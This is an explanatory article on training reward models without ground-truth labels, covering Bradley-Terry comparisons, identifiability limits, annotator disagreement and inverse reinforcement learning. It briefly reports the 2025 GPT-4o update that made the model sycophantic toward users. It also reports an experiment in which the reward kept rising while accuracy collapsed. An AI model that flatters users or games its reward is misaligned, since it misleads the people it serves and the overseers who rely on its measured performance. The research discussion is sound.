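# Reward modelling without ground-truth labels

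## What is missing when no true reward can be observed

A reward model, usually a fine-tuned language model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to measure how good the response is. Developers of chat assistants use reward models to choose between candidate replies and to train the assistant, mostly by reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts and receives a numerical reward for each. A program can score the answer to a sum by comparing it with the correct answer, but there is no record of the right score for advice or a letter of condolence. Developers therefore infer the score from what they can observe, such as which of two replies a person preferred, what people wrote in similar situations, or another language model's judgment.

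### Tasks with an answer key

The easy case shows what the hard one lacks. GSM8K is a collection of grade-school maths problems with stored answers. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, describe a typical way of rewarding a model on it: the model writes out its working and puts the final answer in a box, a short program extracts the contents of the last box, and the reward is 1 if they match the stored answer and 0 if they don't. *DE-Venus* (2026), a paper on training with scarce answers, gives the rule in one line:

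$$R(y, a) = \mathbb{I}[\mathrm{Ans}(y) = a]$$

Here $y$ is the response, $\mathrm{Ans}(y)$ is the answer extracted from it, and $a$ is the stored answer; $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The stored answer is a ground-truth label, meaning a correct recorded value. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It also suits code, because a computer can run the code against tests.

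Even when an answer key exists, checking correctness does not determine what else to reward, or by how much, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out. A developer may also care about style, consistency or length. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) places a band of "semi-verifiable" tasks between the checkable and the fully open-ended. It also notes that a proof checker can accept a formal proof without establishing that the formal statement captures the theorem as stated in words.

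### Latent scores and the oracle reward

Some questions have no answer key. For example, a user who takes tablets for high blood pressure might ask whether they can also take ibuprofen, and the assistant could give any of four replies. A perfect evaluator would score each reply out of 10 for helpfulness and for honesty, then combine the two scores.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Honesty | Total, equal weights | Total, 0.8 on helpfulness |
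|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: careful and full | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| B: terse and correct | 5 | 9 | 7 | 5.8 |
| C: fluent and wrong | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| D: a refusal | 1 | 9 | 5 | 2.6 |

In general terms, a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a latent score $s_k(x, y)$ on each of $K$ dimensions. A dimension is one quality, such as helpfulness, honesty or safety, and "latent" means that the score is real but unobserved. The oracle reward is the true overall score, the one that the perfect evaluator would return:

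$$r^*(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s_k(x, y)$$

The weights $w_k$ add up to 1. In the ibuprofen example, $K$ is 2, and with equal weights the terse correct reply beats the wrong one. Once the weight on helpfulness passes 7/11, or about 0.64, B and C change places and the wrong reply beats the terse correct one. Past 0.875, the wrong reply also beats A.

These numbers are all invented, and in practice nobody sees the marks or the weights. The weighted sum is also an assumption. Someone might hold that no amount of helpfulness makes up for an honesty mark of 2, and a weighted sum cannot express a strict minimum like that.

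The weights given to different reward signals can go wrong in a real product. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become more sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains on several weighted reward signals and that this update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This is the company's interpretation, and the post contains no experiment that isolates the cause.

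### Signals and proxies

Developers do have signals. A signal is anything observable that depends on the latent scores, such as a comparison, a rating, a user's next message, or a click. Comparisons became the standard signal because, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), people cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph of text but can reliably tell which of two paragraphs is better.

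*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), treats the reward as a hidden quantity behind noisy choices. Its example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on replies from many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and recommended checking a recent source. The dataset records that the person preferred the second reply. That preference could reflect the correct name, the caution or the greater length.

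The ibuprofen question has the same ambiguity. An annotator who prefers C to B may put a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, or may weight the two dimensions equally and have failed to notice that C is wrong. The first explanation is a matter of values and the second is a mistake, but both produce the same entry in the data.

A reward model fitted to signals gives an estimate $\hat{r}$ of the oracle reward $r^*$. When someone optimises $\hat{r}$ in place of $r^*$, it becomes a proxy reward. The hope, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes it, is that raising the average proxy reward will also raise the average true reward.

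The literature uses "gold" in two senses that are easy to confuse. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use "gold reward" for the ideal reward, and add that practitioners have no direct access to it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use "gold" for a reward model with 6 billion parameters that stands in for human labellers, so that the experimenters can look up a "true" score. Those scores are true only by stipulation, and only within the experiment.

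### From web text to a trained assistant

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which he continues to update, describes the usual training pipeline. It begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, as in a quiz.

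Developers then fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good replies. In the early recipes, people wrote many of these replies. This step teaches the model the question-and-answer format. Developers next collect preferences by having the model produce two or more replies to the same prompt and asking annotators to pick the best one.

To train the reward model on those choices, developers take a language model, often the fine-tuned one, and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the whole network until preferred replies tend to score above rejected ones, usually under the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring one reply over another a logistic function of the difference in their rewards. In the last step, the assistant model writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores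 them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The model being trained in this step is called the policy, and it can be treated as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to each prompt $x$.

Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later ones, used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open recipe from late 2024, used about a million mostly synthetic instruction examples and about a million preference pairs, followed by a small stage with verifiable rewards on some 10,000 prompts. Later recipes have often trained separate specialist models and merged their skills into one. Some methods, of which direct preference optimization is the best known, adjust the policy directly from preference pairs without building a separate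 reward model, but they still depend on the same comparisons.

A reward model returns a score for any text, sensible or not. *Why reward models are key for alignment*, an early 2024 blog post from Interconnects, fed an off-the-shelf reward model a sentence a few words at a time. "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.305. Adding a comma and the word "what" lowered the score to −0.201. The score rose to 2.377 two words later, at "what do you", then fell to 1.298 for the complete question. The post's writer could not explain the pattern, though he expected the leading companies to have much better models. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, only the differences between scores carry information, so a reply that scores 2.3 is good or bad only relative to other replies.

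### Choosing and training with an estimate

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which does not change the policy. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With the four ibuprofen replies as the samples, selecting by the oracle reward with equal weights would keep A, but selecting by a proxy that overrates fluency might keep C.

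Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and so developers want some measure of how far it has moved. They use the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler). To compute it, draw responses from the new policy, take the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability of each, and average. If the two policies are identical the result is zero. For best-of-n there is a formula, which Gao and colleagues use:

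$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With natural logarithms, this gives 0.64 for n = 4, about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Increasing the number of samples from 1,000 to 60,000 therefore adds only about four units of distance.

In the reinforcement-learning case the usual objective is the average proxy reward minus a penalty, $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The penalty is there because the proxy is imperfect, and a policy that strays far enough can collect a rising proxy reward while the true reward falls. Monteiro Paes and colleagues set out the exact solution, in which $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the starting policy:

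$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat{r}(x, y)/\lambda}$$

Training multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If the starting policy gives each of the four ibuprofen replies a probability of 25 per cent, $\lambda$ is 1 and the proxy equals the equal-weight totals, training raises A to 77 per cent and lowers B to 17 and C, the wrong reply, to 4. If the proxy uses the 0.8 weighting instead, A still comes first, at 61 per cent, but C rises to 33. Best-of-4 selection would therefore choose A under either set of weights, but the policy trained on the second set gives C's dangerous advice a third of the time. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the policy closer to its starting probabilities. At $\lambda = 3$, with equal weights, A reaches only 44 per cent.

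### What "label-free" leaves in

Papers use phrases like "without labels" for quite different situations. The true reward cannot be observed in any of them, but the amount of human input varies.

| What is available | Where the score comes from | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons, but no true scores | A reward model fitted to people's choices | The choices, the prompts and the instructions to annotators |
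| Human text, but no comparisons | Some measure of fit with what people wrote | The text, and an assumption that links it to quality |
| A written description only | A judge: a language model prompted to score responses | The criteria, their weights and the choice of judge |
| The model's own outputs only | Agreement between samples, or the model's confidence | The questions, the pretraining text and a decision on when to stop |

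Human text can serve as evidence even when its writers never meant to evaluate anything. Yang and colleagues describe a method for fiction in which a model drafts a plan for the next chapter of a story. The reward is how much more predictable the plan makes the chapter the author actually wrote, so nobody rates the plan itself.

When only a written description is available, it is often a rubric, a list of criteria for a judge to apply. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses such checklists. Rentschler and Roberts use broader questions, such as "Is the answer correct?", and base the reward on the judge's probability of answering "Yes". People write the questions, and an expert in the subject sets the weights. This is much less human input than a hundred thousand comparisons, but it determines the goal of the training.

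*DE-Venus* distinguishes two main options for questions without trusted answers when only the model's own outputs are available. One is to keep the matching rule from arithmetic but replace the stored answer with a pseudo-label, which is a guess that a model or a rule produces and that training treats as true. For example, majority voting uses the most common answer among many samples. The other option is to compute a reward directly from the model's probabilities, with no target. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) criticizes majority voting because it needs answers that a program can extract and count. Replies A and B about ibuprofen may agree in substance, but they share no final string for a program to match.

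*Soft-SVeRL* also discusses methods that use no rule-based checker but reward the model for reasoning that makes a known correct answer more likely. The known answer is a ground-truth label, so these methods belong in the same category as arithmetic.

Yang and colleagues order the field somewhat differently, in five levels based on what people must keep supplying during training. In the ordinary pipeline, human comparisons belong to the lowest level and the reusable reward model to the second. Rubrics and judges are also on the second level because they apply a human standard. Methods that score against stored text are on the third, along with those that use confidence or majority voting. Ranking by the volume of human material would give a different order, because a rubric may fill a page while a body of text can run to millions of words.

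Even when training uses no labels, they can still be needed to check the result. Rentschler and Roberts trained on GSM8K without showing the judge the stored answers, and accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent. When they trained for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. They could see the collapse because they had kept GSM8K's answer key for measurement. A developer training on questions without an answer key, like the ibuprofen one, would have seen only the rising reward.

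## What comparisons and demonstrations can and cannot determine

More data makes an estimated reward more precise, but some uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data, because two different rewards can lead people to make the same choices. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Whether the oracle reward is identifiable depends on the kind of data and on what the developer assumes about the people who produce it.

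### The Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of comparisons in 1952. Written out for a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, it reads:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a gap of 0 into a probability of one half and a large gap into near certainty. For an annotator who weights helpfulness and honesty equally, the four ibuprofen replies totalled 8.5 for the careful reply A, 7 for the terse correct reply B, 5.5 for the fluent wrong reply C and 5 for the refusal D. This annotator prefers A to C with probability 0.95 and B to C with probability 0.82. Under the model, the 18 per cent of choices in which the annotator picks C over B are noise.

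To fit a reward model, developers minimise the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the reply the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. A pair adds 0.05 to the loss if the reward model puts the preferred reply 3 points ahead, 0.69 if it puts the two level, and 3.05 if it puts the preferred reply 3 points behind. If one reward really lies behind all the choices, then with enough data and a flexible enough model the fitted gaps settle where the predicted probabilities match the observed rates.

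### What unlimited comparisons leave open

The formula depends only on the difference between two replies' scores. Adding 100 to the score of every reply to the ibuprofen question changes no probability, and the same is true of any constant and any prompt. Comparisons between replies to the same prompt therefore cannot show whether an assistant is better at medical questions than at letters of condolence. The constant doesn't affect best-of-n sampling, which ranks replies to one prompt. It doesn't affect training with a KL penalty either, because it multiplies every reply's weight by the same factor and cancels when the weights are normalised to sum to 1. However, a developer who wants to withhold every reply scoring below 5 needs scores that are comparable across prompts.

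The scale of the reward comes from an assumption about noise. Suppose annotators choose the better reply with probability $\sigma(\beta \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap between the two replies and $\beta$ measures how consistently annotators pick the better one. A gap of 3 with $\beta = 1$ and a gap of 1 with $\beta = 3$ both give a probability of 0.95, so the data determine only the product $\beta \Delta$. The standard loss fixes the scale by setting $\beta$ to 1. The scale again has no effect on best-of-n, but it does affect training. If the estimated gaps were a third of their true size, training with a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 1 would have the same effect as using the true gaps with $\lambda = 3$, and reply A's share would fall from 77 to 44 per cent.

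Annotators who never made a mistake would reveal less than annotators who sometimes do. They would choose A over B, B over C and C over D every time, and scores of 100, 7, 6.9 and 0 would fit those choices as well as the true totals. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves in general that noiseless comparisons leave the reward strictly more ambiguous than comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise, because the error rate shows how close two options are. The paper adds that this extra information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair often enough to measure its error rate.

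Asking people about gambles would recover the relative sizes of the gaps in reward without relying on mistakes. If someone is indifferent between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, then B's reward is midway between those of A and C. A full set of such choices determines the reward up to an additive constant and a scale factor, a result that goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern's work on utility in the 1940s.

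### Overall preferences and separate dimensions

Even if the Bradley-Terry model describes annotators perfectly and $\beta$ is known, their overall preferences do not reveal how helpful or how honest a reply is. For example, if helpfulness and honesty count equally towards the overall preference, swapping the two scores of every reply leaves the preference probabilities unchanged.

| Reply | True marks (helpfulness, honesty) | Exchanged marks | Total, equal weights |
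|---|---|---|---|
| A: careful and full | 8, 9 | 9, 8 | 8.5 |
| B: terse and correct | 5, 9 | 9, 5 | 7 |
| C: fluent and wrong | 9, 2 | 2, 9 | 5.5 |
| D: a refusal | 1, 9 | 9, 1 | 5 |

With equal weights, exchanging the marks changes neither the totals nor the preference probabilities. A still beats C 95 per cent of the time, and B still beats C 82 per cent. But under the exchanged marks, C is honest and unhelpful, and the refusal is helpful and dishonest. No number of comparisons from these annotators would show which column of marks is right.

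The same thing happens with any number of dimensions and any weights. Write the latent scores of a reply as a vector $s$ and the weights as a vector $w$, so that the oracle reward is $w^\top s$. Pick any invertible matrix $M$ and define new scores and weights:

$$s' = M s, \qquad w' = (M^{-1})^\top w$$

$$w'^\top s' = w^\top M^{-1} M s = w^\top s = r^*$$

Every reply keeps the same reward, and comparisons depend only on the reward. If the new weights don't add up to 1, dividing them by their sum and multiplying the scores by that sum fixes this, provided the sum isn't zero. Requiring positive weights and scores out of 10 would exclude many choices of $M$, but the exchange in the table satisfies both requirements. With equal weights, moving points from a reply's honesty score to its helpfulness score also leaves every comparison unchanged, even if the number of points differs from reply to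 reply. Methods that claim to recover separate dimensions from overall preferences therefore need some further information or assumption.

### Annotators who want different things

So far we have assumed that all the choices come from a single reward. Suppose instead that half the annotators weight the two qualities equally and the other half give helpfulness a weight of 0.8. The first group prefers B to C with probability 0.82, and the second with probability 0.14. If the dataset doesn't record who belongs to which group, it contains only the pooled rate of 0.48. Under a single reward, that rate would mean a gap of 0.08 points in C's favour, which is nearly a tie, even though neither group thinks the two replies are close.

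For other pairs, the pooled rates give a clue that a single reward does not fit. A beats B 87 per cent of the time, and B beats C 48 per cent of the time. Under a single Bradley-Terry reward, A should then beat C 86 per cent of the time, but the pooled rate is 80 per cent. Training with the usual loss finds the best compromise between these rates without flagging the misfit. A developer who knew each annotator's group and weights could use the disagreement to work out how B and C differ in helpfulness and honesty. The first group's gap of 1.5 in favour of B and the second group's gap of 1.8 in favour of C together imply that B is 4 points less helpful than C and 7 points more honest.

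Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this problem hidden context, meaning anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include who the annotator is, the instructions they followed and lapses of attention. The paper's main theorem is that a pooled reward model ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The theorem assumes that annotators compare random pairs from a fixed set of replies and that the model can give each reply any score.

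The ranking of two replies can depend on which other replies the developer includes. On the ibuprofen replies with the two groups, B beats the other three 51.1 per cent of the time on average and C 51.0 per cent, so the pooled reward model would put B slightly above C. Yet C wins the direct comparison by 52 to 48 and has the higher total averaged over the two groups, 6.55 against 6.4. B gets ahead only because it beats the refusal, D, more reliably. Without D, the averages are 31 per cent for B and 36 per cent for C, which puts C above B.

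In a higher-stakes hypothetical case from the paper, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on its users' preferences. Most of the users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave them out. This slightly improves the replies for the majority but badly harms the minority. A developer who averaged the benefit to each user would keep the information in. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using comparisons alone can always recover the ranking by average benefit. They also find that the ordinary method does recover it if, roughly, hidden context makes the value of every reply vary in the same way. The two groups here violate that condition because their totals differ by 0.3 for A and by 2.1 for C.

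Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who wants C to lose can lower its score by falsely claiming to prefer the refusal to C.

Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response, which is wider where annotators seem to disagree. They tested it on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs of responses for helpfulness and honesty and the other half for harmlessness. In one version of the model, the text of the responses explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores on the helpfulness half, 77 per cent on the harmlessness half and only 53 per cent when the two were combined. The model detected the mixture without data on which instructions applied to each pair.

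They then took prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers, each with one safe and one harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher in 25.1 per cent of cases. The other version of the distributional model did so in 32.1 per cent of cases when they used its average score, but in only 13.4 per cent when they used a pessimistic score from the bottom of each distribution. With the pessimistic score, its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2 per cent, against 68.2 for the ordinary model. A model trained on the harmlessness half alone scored the harmful response higher in 3.7 per cent of cases, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. These figures are for scores on ready-made responses, and an assistant trained on those scores might behave differently.

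### How much ambiguity matters

A reward that is not identifiable may still be good enough. Skalse and colleagues make this precise with two functions. Let $f(R)$ be the data that people with reward $R$ would produce in unlimited quantity. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no learner can distinguish the two rewards, so $f$ sorts all possible rewards into groups, and the most a learner can do is find the right group. Let $g(R)$ be whatever the developer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient for that purpose if

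$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

In words, rewards that the data cannot tell apart must all lead to the same result. The framework gives the following for replies to a single prompt.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays open | Best-of-n sampling | Training with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons, noise level known | A constant | Unaffected | Unaffected |
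| Noisy comparisons, noise level unknown | A constant and the scale | Unaffected | Acts as if $\lambda$ were wrong |
| Noiseless comparisons | Everything but the order | Unaffected | Final probabilities undetermined |
| Demonstrations by a perfect writer | Everything but which reply is best | Works only if the best reply is among the samples | Final probabilities undetermined |

The last row covers demonstrations. Inferring a reward from behaviour is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. A perfect writer always produces reply A, which fits every reward that ranks A highest. As with comparisons, an imperfect writer is more informative. If people write each reply with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, they produce A 77 per cent of the time and B 17 per cent, and the logarithm of the ratio recovers the reward gap of 1.5 between them.

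Tasks with several steps leave more of the reward undetermined. Adding a bonus for reaching an intermediate state and subtracting it on leaving, known as potential shaping, does not change which behaviour is best. For a single reply, this reduces to the constant per prompt. Demonstrations also reveal only the average reward over an action's possible outcomes. If an AI agent sends an email that has an even chance of getting an answer, rewards of 5 with an answer and 5 without one have the same average as rewards of 1,005 and −995. If the chance of an answer rises to 51 per cent, the first average is still 5, but the second rises to 25. This is why Skalse and colleagues find that a reward learned in one environment can be almost unconstrained in another, even though most kinds of data are enough to find the best policy in the original one.

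Combining two kinds of data helps when each resolves something the other leaves open. The paper argues that most sources share similar gaps within one environment, and that data from several environments would do more to narrow them.

### Wrong assumptions about behaviour

All this assumes that the learner's model of human behaviour is correct. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) drops that assumption for demonstrations. The learner models the data as coming from $f$, but they come from a different process $g$. It therefore infers a reward $R_H$ such that $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward. The learner is robust to the error if $R_H$ is guaranteed to be equivalent to $R^*$ for the intended purpose.

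How much error a learner can tolerate in its model of demonstrators depends on what it assumes and what the developer needs. A learner that assumes demonstrators are perfect tolerates no error. Another learner might assume that people are exponentially more likely to take better actions. If the developer only needs to know which actions are best, this learner finds them as long as people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the developer needs the full ranking of policies, it can be wrong only about the noise level $\beta$.

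Suppose people asked to write replies to the ibuprofen question produce A 60 per cent of the time, the refusal D 30 per cent, B 8 per cent and C 2 per cent, because refusals are quick to write. The learner correctly puts A first, but it places D 1.3 points above B, although under equal weights D belongs 2 points below B. Best-of-n would wrongly choose D whenever the samples included B and D but not A.

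Some of Skalse and Abate's results are much more pessimistic. Even a tiny mistake about the environment's dynamics, or about how heavily people discount later rewards, can in the worst case leave the inferred reward far from the true one. The result about discounting does not apply when an episode ends after a single reply, since there is no later reward to discount, but it does apply to agents that act over many steps. These theorems prove that bad cases exist, but not how often they occur. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 experimental study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour did produce large errors, and better models reduced them.

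### Preferences or mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without further assumptions, we cannot infer from the same data both what people want and how they err. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions, mistakes included. For any reward, some planner would produce the observed behaviour. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper, singled out the extreme case of a planner paired with the exact opposite of the true reward.

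The Bradley-Terry formula shows how this works. Reverse the sign of every reward and set $\beta$ to −1:

$$\sigma\big(-1 \cdot (-r_1 + r_2)\big) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Comparisons can't distinguish an annotator who wants good replies and usually picks them from one who wants bad replies but reliably picks the good ones by mistake. The second case is implausible, but a more realistic one is an annotator who picks reply C over reply B, either because they prefer C or by mistake.

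Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that choosing the simplest combination of reward and planner that fits the behaviour does not pick out the true one. A perfectly rational planner with a reward for doing exactly what the person did also fits, and it takes little more to write down than the behaviour itself, whereas the true combination must also contain the information about which actions were mistakes. Watching the person in more environments could narrow the ambiguities in the previous sections, where the learner already knew how rewards turn into behaviour, but it doesn't help here.

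Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs simple "normative" assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply. These assumptions can be modest. For example, Skalse and Abate prove that if people choose the best action more often than any other, a learner can identify that action without an accurate model of their errors. Training a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss already assumes that $\beta$ is positive, meaning that people choose the better of two options more often than the worse one.

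A developer can also learn more from an anchor set, a small sample with trusted labels. For example, an annotator might judge pairs in which a pharmacist has confirmed that one reply contains an error. If the annotator catches nearly all of these errors, a preference for C over B looks like a matter of values, but if the annotator misses most of them, it looks like a mistake. This inference assumes that people notice errors about as well on unchecked questions as on checked ones. A developer can defend or strengthen that assumption by choosing the anchor questions carefully. It is weakest on questions too hard even for the expert, where no trusted labels are available.

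### Learning from a finite sample

Unlimited data is an unrealistic assumption, but it helps show what is impossible. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask when a finite sample is enough. In their setting, each reply is either acceptable or not, and the true reward belongs to a known set of candidate reward functions. The learner sees prompts, each with $k$ sampled replies marked as acceptable or not. It must then pick an acceptable reply from $k$ new samples on a new prompt. The policy that generates the samples must produce an acceptable reply with some minimum probability. If that minimum is 25 per cent, 12 samples include at least one acceptable reply more than 95 per cent of the time.

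Whether the learner can succeed depends on a combinatorial dimension of the set of candidate reward functions. A list of pairs of replies, each pair answering some prompt, qualifies if, for every way of naming a winner in each pair, the set contains a reward function that accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers. The dimension is the length of the longest qualifying list. Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible if and only if this dimension is finite. The verdicts on some pairs in a qualifying list give no information about the rest, so if such lists can be arbitrarily long, any finite sample can leave the learner guessing about most of the pairs.

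When the dimension is finite, the learner can train a comparator on pairs with one acceptable and one unacceptable reply, then hold a tournament among the new samples and return the reply with the most wins. If the comparator gets every such pair right and $b$ of the samples are unacceptable, each acceptable reply beats all $b$ of them, while an unacceptable reply can beat at most the other $b - 1$, so the winner is acceptable.

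One of their examples shows that choosing well can be easier than learning the reward. Suppose every candidate reward accepts a careful reply to any question, but the candidates disagree about terse replies in every possible way. No finite set of training examples would reveal whether a terse reply to a new question is acceptable. The learner can still choose correctly without training by returning the careful reply if one was sampled and the terse reply otherwise. If only the terse reply was sampled, it must be acceptable if any sampled reply is.

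Practical reward models easily meet the condition that the dimension is finite. A model with 6 billion parameters of 16 bits each can represent only finitely many functions, which caps the dimension at 96 billion. But a finite dimension doesn't guarantee efficiency, because the number of prompts their method needs grows roughly in proportion to the dimension. The more demanding assumptions are that the true reward is among the candidates and that every mark is correct. Such marks are ground-truth labels, so the theorem fits the ibuprofen question less well than it fits tasks where a program can check the answers. Hanneke and colleagues leave open the case closest to ordinary reward modelling, in which rewards are real numbers and the learner sees only which of two replies someone preferred.

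## Inferring a reward from what people write

Collecting comparisons takes a lot of work, because someone has to read both replies and choose the better one. People have also written enormous amounts of text without rating anything, including expert answers, web pages and users' messages to chatbots. Each of these can serve as a signal, given an assumption that links the text to quality. The assumption can be that good responses resemble expert answers, that a good response follows from its prompt as naturally as one paragraph of a web page follows from the last, or that users react better to better replies.

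### A classifier as a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to learn a reward that can score new responses, which fine-tuning on the demonstrations does not provide. One common method trains a classifier, called a discriminator, to distinguish the experts' responses from the policy's.

Let $\mu(y \mid x)$ be the probability that an expert answers prompt $x$ with response $y$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the policy does. The discriminator sees equal numbers of responses from both sources and outputs $D$, its estimate of the probability that a response came from an expert. For any one response, training maximises

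$$\mu \log D + \pi \log(1 - D)$$

The derivative with respect to $D$ is $\mu/D - \pi/(1-D)$. Setting it to zero gives the best possible discriminator:

$$D^* = \frac{\mu}{\mu + \pi}, \qquad \log \frac{D^*}{1 - D^*} = \log \frac{\mu}{\pi}$$

The last quantity is a log density ratio. It is positive when experts write a response more often than the policy does, and negative when they write it less often. We can't write down $\mu$ for a human expert, but we can train the discriminator using only samples.

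Suppose, as before, that people answering the ibuprofen question write the careful reply A 60 per cent of the time, the refusal D 30 per cent, the terse correct reply B 8 per cent and the fluent wrong reply C 2 per cent. If the policy produces each reply a quarter of the time, the log ratios are 0.88 for A, 0.18 for D, −1.14 for B and −2.53 for C. The reward ranks A first and C last but, as in the earlier example, ranks the quickly written refusal above the terse correct reply.

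If training uses this reward with a KL penalty weight $\lambda$ of 1, the exact solution multiplies $\pi$ by $\mu/\pi$, so the policy ends up with the experts' probabilities. A weaker penalty moves the policy past those probabilities. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the probability of A rises to 79 per cent and that of C falls almost to zero.

The reward also depends on the policy. If the policy writes A half the time but refuses only 10 per cent of the time, the refusal scores 1.10 and A scores 0.18, because the policy underproduces refusals. Best-of-n sampling would then pick the refusal over A, the careful reply, whenever both were sampled. The log ratio therefore measures how a particular policy should change more than how good a response is, and it is zero for every response once the policy matches the experts.

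With unlimited data and a large enough model, ordinary fine-tuning would also reach the experts' probabilities. The two methods differ when the model can't match the experts exactly. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024), an early version of this approach for language models, shows that fine-tuning minimises the KL divergence from the experts to the policy. This heavily penalises the policy for giving low probability to anything an expert wrote, so the policy spreads its probability widely. Training with the discriminator's log ratio minimises the divergence in the other direction, which penalises the policy for writing things that experts rarely write and makes it concentrate on a narrower set of responses.

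### Hiding the experts' style

A discriminator that reads the full text will use any difference it can find. If the experts write longer paragraphs or open with a particular phrase, it will reward those habits whether or not they improve a response. Sun and van der Schaar addressed this by training the discriminator to separate a fine-tuned model's outputs from those of the same model before fine-tuning, and they used the resulting score for best-of-n selection. Because the two models are closely related, their outputs have fewer incidental differences.

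PARED, a method from July 2026, hides the text from the discriminator altogether. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, describe the procedure:

1. Collect demonstrations. In the main experiment these were 4,000 responses to prompts from HH-RLHF, half written for adults and half for children.
2. Reduce each response to eight numbers: a helpfulness mark and a harmlessness mark from a judge, five proportions describing its topics, and its length.
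3. For each audience, fit a logistic discriminator to the eight numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. This makes 44 terms, each with a coefficient that anyone can inspect. The reward is $\log D$.
4. Use the reward to choose among samples, or to train the policy with a KL penalty. During training, keep refitting the discriminator to the policy's latest responses.

Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 rather than humans wrote the demonstrations, following instructions for each audience. The experiments therefore test whether the method can recover the behaviour of one model, which is more consistent than human writers would be.

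The reranking experiment used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as the policy. The discriminator scored a random demonstration above a random policy response 83 per cent of the time for adults and 91 per cent for children. The reward was much less effective for selecting among the policy's own responses. When it was used to pick the best of 16 samples, a separate judge preferred that sample to a random one in 58.2 per cent of the cases without a tie. For adults the figure was 54.1 per cent, with a confidence interval that included 50 per cent. Telling GPT-5.1's writing from another model's is easier than ranking 16 similar responses from one model, and Wiliński and colleagues found that the samples varied little.

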